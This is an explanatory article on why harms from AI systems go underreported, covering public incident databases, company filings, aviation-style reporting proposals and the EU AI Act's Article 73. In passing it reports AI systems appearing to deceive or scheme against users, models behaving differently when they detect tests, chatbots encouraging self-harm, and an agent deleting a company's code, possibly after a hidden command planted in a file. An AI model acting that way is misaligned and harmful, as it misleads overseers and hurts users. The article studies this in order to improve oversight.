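# Underreporting of AI incidents and gaps in monitoring harm after deployment

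## What an AI incident is, and what the public databases catch

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Examples include a robotaxi injuring a cyclist and police arresting the wrong person after a false facial recognition match. Underreporting is the gap between the harms that occur and those that reach a given record, such as a regulator's file, a company's annual report or a public database. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had systems for reporting failures. AI has few such systems, so much of what researchers know about harm from AI systems in use comes from databases that volunteers and software compile from news reports.

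The definition above follows the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that develops common policy standards. The definition covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. A near miss is a narrower category, an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

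Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include both harms and near misses, and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two researchers can therefore give different totals for the same year and both be right by their own definitions.

Exposure is the number of people, decisions or conversations in which a given harm could occur. A chatbot with a hundred million users has far more chances to cause harm than one with a thousand, even if the second is much more harmful per conversation.

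### How harms drop out of the record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI failure caused it, and make a record that survives. That record has to reach someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up for a database and judged to be within its scope.

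Some harms go unreported because nobody sees the overall pattern. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single borrower has the means to pursue the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Some people know that something bad happened to them but not that software was involved, so they don't allege an AI incident. For example, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored their application. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants for employers.

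Even people who trace a harm to an AI system may not report it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on the platform X about AI systems that appeared to deceive or work against their users, notes that professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality. Aviation deals with this problem by letting staff report in confidence. Less technical users may not realise what they saw was worth reporting.

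Reporting an incident to an authority also doesn't necessarily make it public. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to publish them.

Even a published story can take years to enter a database. In the summer of 2026, Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton also added a group of cases from Kosovo that had received little or no attention from media abroad, and found them only by deliberately working backward through local coverage. Part of the delay comes from manual work. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors link each new report to an incident by hand. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that, for incidents with both dates available, the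 database date trailed the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases.

These losses multiply. If half of all harms survived each of five steps (an invented figure), about 3% would reach the database.

### AIID, AIM and their dependence on news

The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, trace the AIID to Sean McGregor, who took the idea from aviation, where incident reporting had helped make flying much safer. Its founders hoped that companies and governments would collect and share data too. Eight years in, that has not happened as hoped, according to a note on the AIID's site. The OECD started AIM later, and its *AI Incidents* dates the monitor's first phase to 2023.

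| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About 2018 | 2023 |
| Definition | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of the OECD's listed harms |
| Sources | Submissions from contributors, mostly news articles, with some legal filings, academic articles and social media posts | News articles that the platform Event Registry gathers and clusters |
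| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents; harms yet to occur are "issues" | No category of their own; can enter as hazards |
| Size in November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| Fuller account | Paeth and colleagues | OECD |

AIM is roughly ten times larger, but it may not catch ten times as many harms. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that more than a third of its entries were hazards. The live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for 10 November 2026 includes a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. AIM's software also gathers articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage, of a lawsuit for example, is likely to become a separate entry.

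A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has a wider scope that includes job displacement and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the repository with the AIID and found that both accept submissions from anyone and review them before publication.

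Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases, removed duplicates and dropped AIM entries in which no harm had occurred. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129, more than two-thirds, came from AIM alone.

AIM can also dominate the datasets that researchers build from it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They found that harms to children's dignity, representation and psychological health were the most common, and that these harms were more often associated with misuse, weak governance and ill-suited deployment than with defects in the model. They stress that these findings describe public reporting, and list selection effects and uneven geographic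 coverage among the limits.

The selection effects arise because reporters need an event with a date, a victim and, ideally, a familiar name. A fatal robotaxi crash has all of these. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, fits much less well because Paeth and colleagues could not say when the harm began or ended. Harms spread thinly over thousands of people, such as those caused by a recommendation system that amplifies misinformation, may be impossible to notice in any one person's life.

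Large companies get more coverage because readers know them. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to corporate filings. Some of that share must reflect how many people use their products, but the researchers warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking firms.

Language and distance also affect which incidents the databases record. Most AIID contributors submit articles they have read, and 123 named people supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, so the collection depends on what those people happen to read. AIM is probably less skewed, since its software takes in stories from Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria and Korea, but it still depends on what editors in each country choose to print. Those choices can strongly favor some places over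 others. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites Eisensee and Strömberg's earlier finding that a natural disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in US media.

### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

The number of incidents in a database is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

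A change in any of them moves the count. The following figures, for an imaginary chatbot, are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Harm per conversation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Chance of being recorded | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | 15 |

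The incident count triples from the first year to the second, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before. Reporters then lose interest, and the count falls by half even though actual harm doubles.

Recorded incidents have risen steeply. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. The counts alone can't support that conclusion because they don't account for growth in use. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 300 million in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, while the index's count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. This doesn't prove that AI became safer, since the index covers far more than chatbots and nobody knows how the chance of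 an incident being recorded changed.

The counts also depend on how editors work. The AIID assigned 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton warns against treating clusters in the later batch, including the Kosovo one, as measures of how often harms occurred. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the volume of AI coverage but not for how many people use the systems. The OECD accordingly presents *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* as a study of shifts in media coverage.

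### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the three quantities with methods from epidemiology, where incomplete reporting and unknown populations are common problems. An analyst starts with a monitoring question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events of this kind occur per period? To write the question, the analyst must define what would count as a case before looking for any.

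The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best tier of evidence available. The top tier is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The second is estimates that combine several partial sources, and the third is ranges from domain experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst abstains. Incident databases mainly provide a lower bound for the harm estimate. The overall result is assigned the same confidence as the weakest estimate.

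Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Unlike estimating the level of harm, comparing two periods doesn't require knowing what share of harms a source catches, provided that share stays constant. If it is 1% in both years, the 1% cancels when one year's figure is divided by the other's. The comparison can mislead when the share changes, as it does when a topic becomes newsworthy. To allow for error, the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate and runs a simulation that draws many possible values. The simulation produces a probability for each trajectory and a probability that the question is unclassifiable.

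Their main case study concerns chatbots and self-harm in the United States. The question is how many conversations there were in 2024 and in 2025 in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides. For 2025 it found 12, to which it assigned between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal ideation, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about many people. Two of the composites account for nearly all of this range. One concerns chatbot personas that appeared to promote various harms, and the other rests on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal ideation. AIM had 8 matches for 2024 and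 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week, as Çelebi calculated in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The AIID had 12 matching entries for the whole of 2025.

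The million figure describes the state of people who write to ChatGPT, not harms caused by AI, and many of them may have been in that state before they opened it. Some will have received a good answer, perhaps one that helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, an update raised the share of suicide-related answers that met the company's standard from 77% to 91%. The 0.15% measures exposure, the pool of conversations in which a bad answer could do damage. This is also a reason to distrust the AIID range of 10,014 to 110,025 as a minimum, since part of it comes from reading a statement about distressed users as a count of injuries.

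Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimate by applying the 0.15% rate to estimated US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They multiplied these by the share of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The result was roughly 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by about 3, so the rate of harm per relevant conversation fell by nearly half. They classify the trajectory as Mitigating, with medium confidence. In their simulation, that label received 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

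The direction seems plausible, but the result relies on one company's data. A single rate from October 2025 is used for both years and for every rival chatbot, so the threefold growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in users. The test conversations were chosen to be challenging, and ordinary ones are presumably easier to answer well, which would make the figure of 4 million too high. Mengesha and colleagues add that the average may hide a worse trend among teenagers, who favour character-based companions on platforms such as Character.AI. Despite the "Mitigating" label, there were also 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

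The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies may know of harms that no journalist has heard about, and those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues tested how far this duty leads companies to disclose AI harms. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system in at least one known incident. They used language models, with checks by human coders, to sort the incidents and the risk passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the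 company had filings from before and after, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so at the next opportunity.

In half of the incidents (950), the company did not name the risk type before or after the event. In 845 it named the risk type both before and after, and in only 99 it did so for the first time afterwards. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

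Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, and no Alphabet filing before or after the event mentioned such a risk.

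A sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure, so the true coverage is probably lower than half. Nondisclosure doesn't necessarily mean concealment, because the law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a harm to the public may cost the company nothing. The undisclosed share has also dropped, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of that drop seems to come from companies adding AI risks to their filings after ChatGPT's release rather than in response to their own incidents, since only 6% of new disclosures followed a similar incident at the same company within the previous year.

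The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. All 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, so the study measures how many known harms companies leave out of their filings but cannot detect harms that nobody reported.

### The number nobody has

There appears to be no published estimate of how many AI incidents go unrecorded. An obvious way to estimate this would be capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals and epidemiologists use to count cases of disease. If two independent lists of sizes *a* and *b* share *m* entries, the total number of incidents is about *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, hypothetical lists of 100 and 80 incidents that share 40 entries imply a total of about 200, of which 60 are on neither list.

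AI incident databases violate the assumption of independence. The AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same news stories, which inflates the overlap between them. If the two invented lists had shared 64 entries because both copied from the same newspapers, the formula would give a total of 125, and the estimate of missing incidents would fall from 60 to 9. Harms that no outlet covers will almost never appear in either database, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many there are.

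Aviation accident researchers faced a more extreme version of the problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate missed events by comparing a new dataset with two global accident lists. The plan failed because the dataset already included both lists, and no statistical adjustment could make them independent again.

A better estimate for AI would need a source that does not depend on news coverage. *Scheming in the wild* similarly concludes that the true rate of scheming is almost certainly higher than posts on X suggest, and that it is impossible to determine how much higher without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

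## Proposals for reporting systems like those of aviation and medicine

Incident data that does not rely on news coverage would have to come from the people who see AI systems fail, many of whom work for the companies that build or use those systems. Researchers have proposed collecting their reports through systems like those used in aviation and medicine.

The proposals start from the limits of testing models before release, since many harms depend on who uses a model and for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly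 on standard benchmarks. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently after release.

Companies can see much of what happens after they release AI systems, but governments mostly can't. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares this to social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers learned about problems such as damage to mental health only once there was a crisis.

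Bengio and colleagues found the same gap when they reviewed particular harms. There are many documented cases of criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The lack of incident reporting also makes it hard to judge how well developers' safeguards work, or how consistently developers apply them. The review makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio and colleagues thought the newest reporting laws were too recent to assess.

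*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities that came out of an April 2025 conference of scientists from competing companies and countries. In a paragraph about keeping logs of what AI systems do, the first edition describes shared incident reporting as a "potential" area of mutual interest, meaning that rivals might gain from doing it together. It notes that competing aircraft manufacturers voluntarily share data about accidents.

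The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), drops the word "potential" and moves the point to a section on responding to incidents, within a new part on making society more resilient. Casper and Mindermann also list shared incident reporting among the few measures that matter in every policy area they cover, from cyberattacks to child safety, and ask policymakers to set up reporting infrastructure for frontier developers.

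This is still agreement on a principle. The document excludes policy research and leaves open who would report what to whom. The comparison with aircraft makers concerns companies pooling data about accidents, whereas the aviation system that AI proposals most often cite collects reports from individuals about events that usually hurt nobody.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

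The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which knows a lot about aviation but can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The result is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, list pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews among those who use it. A report goes through these steps:

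1. A pilot who has, say, strayed from an assigned altitude sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details in a separate section.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the account and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. If the account points to a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the pilot.
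4. They strip out identifying details and return the section with the pilot's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
5. NASA adds the stripped account to a public database and discusses selected cases in a newsletter.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA knows who filed a report for long enough to ask them questions.

FAA policy also gives pilots an incentive to report. Someone who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days escapes a fine or a licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation that it learns about from another source, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

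NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. The reports are useful for finding out what goes wrong and why, but their number, like the counts in AI incident databases, can't be used to measure how dangerous flying is.

Aircraft operators must report significant accidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which sends investigators, reads the flight recorders and publishes what it thinks caused the crash. It can recommend changes but can't order them. The NTSB works from physical evidence, whereas ASRS relies on what people noticed and are willing to admit.

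### Designs for AI

Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting for AI, along with a channel for the public. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), the full paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues behind a Stanford brief, proposes a narrower start, with a short list of severe events that developers must report and voluntary reporting for the rest.

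| | ASRS | Dixon and Frase | Gailmard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Organisations involved with AI, for incidents that regulations specify | Core AI developers, for narrowly defined severe events |
| Who may report | People who work in aviation | Other organisations, individuals, journalists and watchdogs | Businesses that build on the models, and end users |
| Who receives reports | NASA | An independent outside body, such as a government agency or professional association | Existing agencies where possible, with coordination between them |
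| What follows | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | A new independent agency investigates significant incidents | Agencies assess risks and regularly revise what counts as reportable |

The two designs for AI incident reporting address different problems. Dixon and Frase worry mainly about missing data, and about data that can't be combined because each sector defines harm in its own way. They propose a common minimum standard that every agency can adapt. Gailmard and colleagues worry that too many trivial reports would obscure the important ones and overwhelm an agency with few staff. They point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic, one of the companies it would have to keep up with, had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon. They would send reports of AI failures in medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA),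 which already takes compulsory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from clinicians and patients.

Requiring reports only for a short list of severe events is easier to administer, but it would miss the slow and scattered harms that news coverage also misses. Those would have to be reported through the voluntary channel.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, without settling on a single design. They set out seven choices that any designer has to make:

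- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
- whether it takes near misses and hazards as well as harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, from sharing information to taking regulatory action

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Companies will soon stop reporting their failures to a regulator that fines them for what they report. For this reason, few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each. They also favour taking reports from many kinds of people. In one study of an emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers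 also reported some.

Reports from affected people could also expose patterns like the one in the imagined credit-scoring model, which penalised certain postcodes. If 200 complaints came from the same few postcodes, a regulator would have reason to audit the lender. But some groups complain more readily than others. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 1,000 people in each of two districts. If 10% of them complain in the first district and 2% in the second, the regulator receives 100 complaints from the first and 20 from the second, and wrongful rejections appear five times as common in the first. An auditor can correct for this only with independent evidence of how often each group reports, or with the lender's own records.

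Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, need fuller reports. Wei and Heim list an incident in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A description of the damage would not reveal the cause. The user might have given a vague instruction, or the company might have given the agent more access than it needed. Someone might have planted a hidden command in a file that the agent read, or the model might have made a bad decision. Each cause calls for a fix by a different party. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it received, which tools and permissions it had, and what it did at each step.

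This is why Tegmark and colleagues tied incident reporting to logs. Dixon and Frase similarly recommend exploring automatic data collection, modeled on flight recorders. But Casper and Mindermann note that the tools for monitoring agents are mostly inside individual systems. When a user reports that the files are gone, often only the company running the agent can supply the log.

Congress has considered only modest steps in this direction. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a bill that a House committee approved in September 2024. The bill would have required a report on setting up an incident database.

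### Does compulsory reporting catch more?

New York State requires hospitals to report adverse events, and its system recorded 11,028 between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. Dixon and Frase conclude that voluntary systems are likely to miss data needed for safety work.

The ratio of more than 60 to 1 probably overstates the effect of mandatory reporting. The Joint Commission collected "sentinel events", which involve death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's definition may have been broader. But the definitions would have to differ enormously to account for the whole gap.

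Their evidence from roads has a similar weakness. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes and those of automated vehicles, and it recorded 522 in less than two years. An investigation takes far more work than logging a report, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. But the order gave the regulator hundreds of cases to count and compare, which is roughly what AI researchers lack.

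It is harder to show that the reports made anyone safer. New York used its data to write rules in 2001 to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part, and these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, a drop of eight could easily be due to chance.

Voluntary reporting can also work very well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, although US rules don't require it. At least ten other systems feed reports into the main one, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports. However, bird strikes are especially easy to report because they happen at a known moment, often leave a dent, and give the crew little reason to feel ashamed.

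### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Most AI failures are less obvious than aviation incidents such as bird strikes. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude knows from training and published procedures what the altitude should have been. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and gets a wrong answer may never find out. If a diagnostic program and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has anything to report until the patient falls ill, and by then the link to the software may be hard to see.

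The number of potential reports is also a problem. Pilots and controllers are a fairly small group, and NASA's analysts can phone them. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had filed a report each week, about 4 million reports would have arrived in a year, about 40 times as many as NASA handles. Software could sort them, but analysts could phone only a small sample of the people who sent them.

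The immunity that makes ASRS attractive to pilots also means little to an ordinary AI user. Pilots report partly because doing so can save their licence, whereas a chatbot user has no licence to lose. Engineers at AI companies and professionals who use AI under a duty of care, such as doctors, are in a position more like a pilot's. They can recognise a near miss, and they may fear for their jobs if they describe one. In aviation, the FAA already has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim.

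For reports from the general public, medicine is a closer parallel than aviation. Millions of patients take drugs without being able to judge whether a symptom is a side effect, so the FDA accepts their reports but places the legal duty to report on the manufacturer. The comparison is imperfect, though. A drug stays chemically the same, while a developer may change an AI model every few weeks, so a report that doesn't identify the version could describe a fault that no longer exists.

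AI suits shared reporting better than aviation does in one respect. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them. A hospital that reports a failure could therefore warn a bank that uses the same model.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, which keeps others from learning from them. Gailmard and colleagues argue that a reporting system must make reporting worthwhile, or companies will comply only superficially. They also concede that voluntary systems with legal protections still suffer from underreporting and incomplete information.

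Critics can answer that secrecy harms people. A family that believes a chatbot encouraged a suicide needs to know whether the company had seen similar cases. If those cases are kept confidential, the family, a court and future customers may never learn of them. ASRS is also unusually confidential. Of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, eight, including the FDA's, give the public access to their data. ASRS is the only one they mark as closed, although it publishes anonymised accounts.

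The best reply to the critics is that the family would not get those facts under an open system either, because employees would not write them down. A law can also protect a report without hiding the event it describes. When the FAA learns of a violation from radar data, it can still use that data even if the pilot has reported the violation to NASA. An AI law could work the same way, letting courts demand a company's logs and internal messages but not the employee's report.

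The best reply to the supporters is that companies often fail to prevent harm for reasons other than ignorance. Casper and Mindermann observe that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. Sharing lessons confidentially adds little in such cases. Making the failure public might change what the company does, because it exposes the company to lawsuits and lost customers.

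Each reply seems right about a different kind of event. For a near miss that an engineer notices, the main danger is that nobody outside the team hears of it, and protecting the engineer does the public very little harm. Once someone has died or been seriously injured, other people have a claim to the facts, and the company usually has records that don't depend on anyone's candour. Aviation makes roughly the same distinction. ASRS doesn't protect reports of accidents, so it is no precedent for keeping serious AI harms confidential. The NTSB publishes its findings on accidents. US law bars plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions about cause as evidence in a suit for damages, but lets them use the facts its investigators gathered.

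Even for near misses, anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights take off every day, so a report without names could come from almost any crew. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a detailed description of a failure may reveal which one was involved. NASA's method could hide the engineer's identity but probably not the employer's, so the employer would still have a reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

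## Legal duties to report, and the criticism of the EU's Article 73

A legal duty may lead employers to report failures they would rather not disclose. The EU's AI Act contains two such duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers systemic-risk models, the general-purpose AI models subject to the Act's strictest model rules.

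| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems (the firms that develop them or place them on the market) | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| Who receives reports | Usually the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
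| Start | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
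- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

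The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, describes the duties that follow a serious incident. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

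Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, must also inform the provider and the authority when they identify a serious incident. The Commission interprets this to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations.

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looked for problems would rarely have to report any. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. The EU had intended to set a binding template for providers' monitoring plans but dropped it in July 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

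The duty for systemic-risk models is less precise. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which leaves open how the definition applies to a model that many systems use. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer must tell the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI fills some of the gap with reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also published a reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

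### How the Commission reads Article 73

The Commission's draft guidance treats an AI system as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, even if a person made the final decision. For example, if a doctor gives the wrong treatment because software misread a scan, the software has indirectly caused the harm. The test applies only when people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way.

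The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. Article 3(49) applies the word "serious" to the other three harms but not to infringements of these rights. The Commission still treats seriousness as a requirement, and would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) A credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable would therefore meet the test for causation but not the test for seriousness, while a system that excludes everyone from certain neighbourhoods would meet both.

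The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Its narrow reading also matches the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which includes the word "serious" for rights violations. But legislators left that word out of the law, and the Commission cannot amend it through guidance. If a provider relied on the narrow reading and someone challenged it, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

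A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious to qualify. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, lost records that nobody can reconstruct and equipment that takes years to replace. A blackout that engineers repaired in six hours would probably not qualify, however many people it affected.

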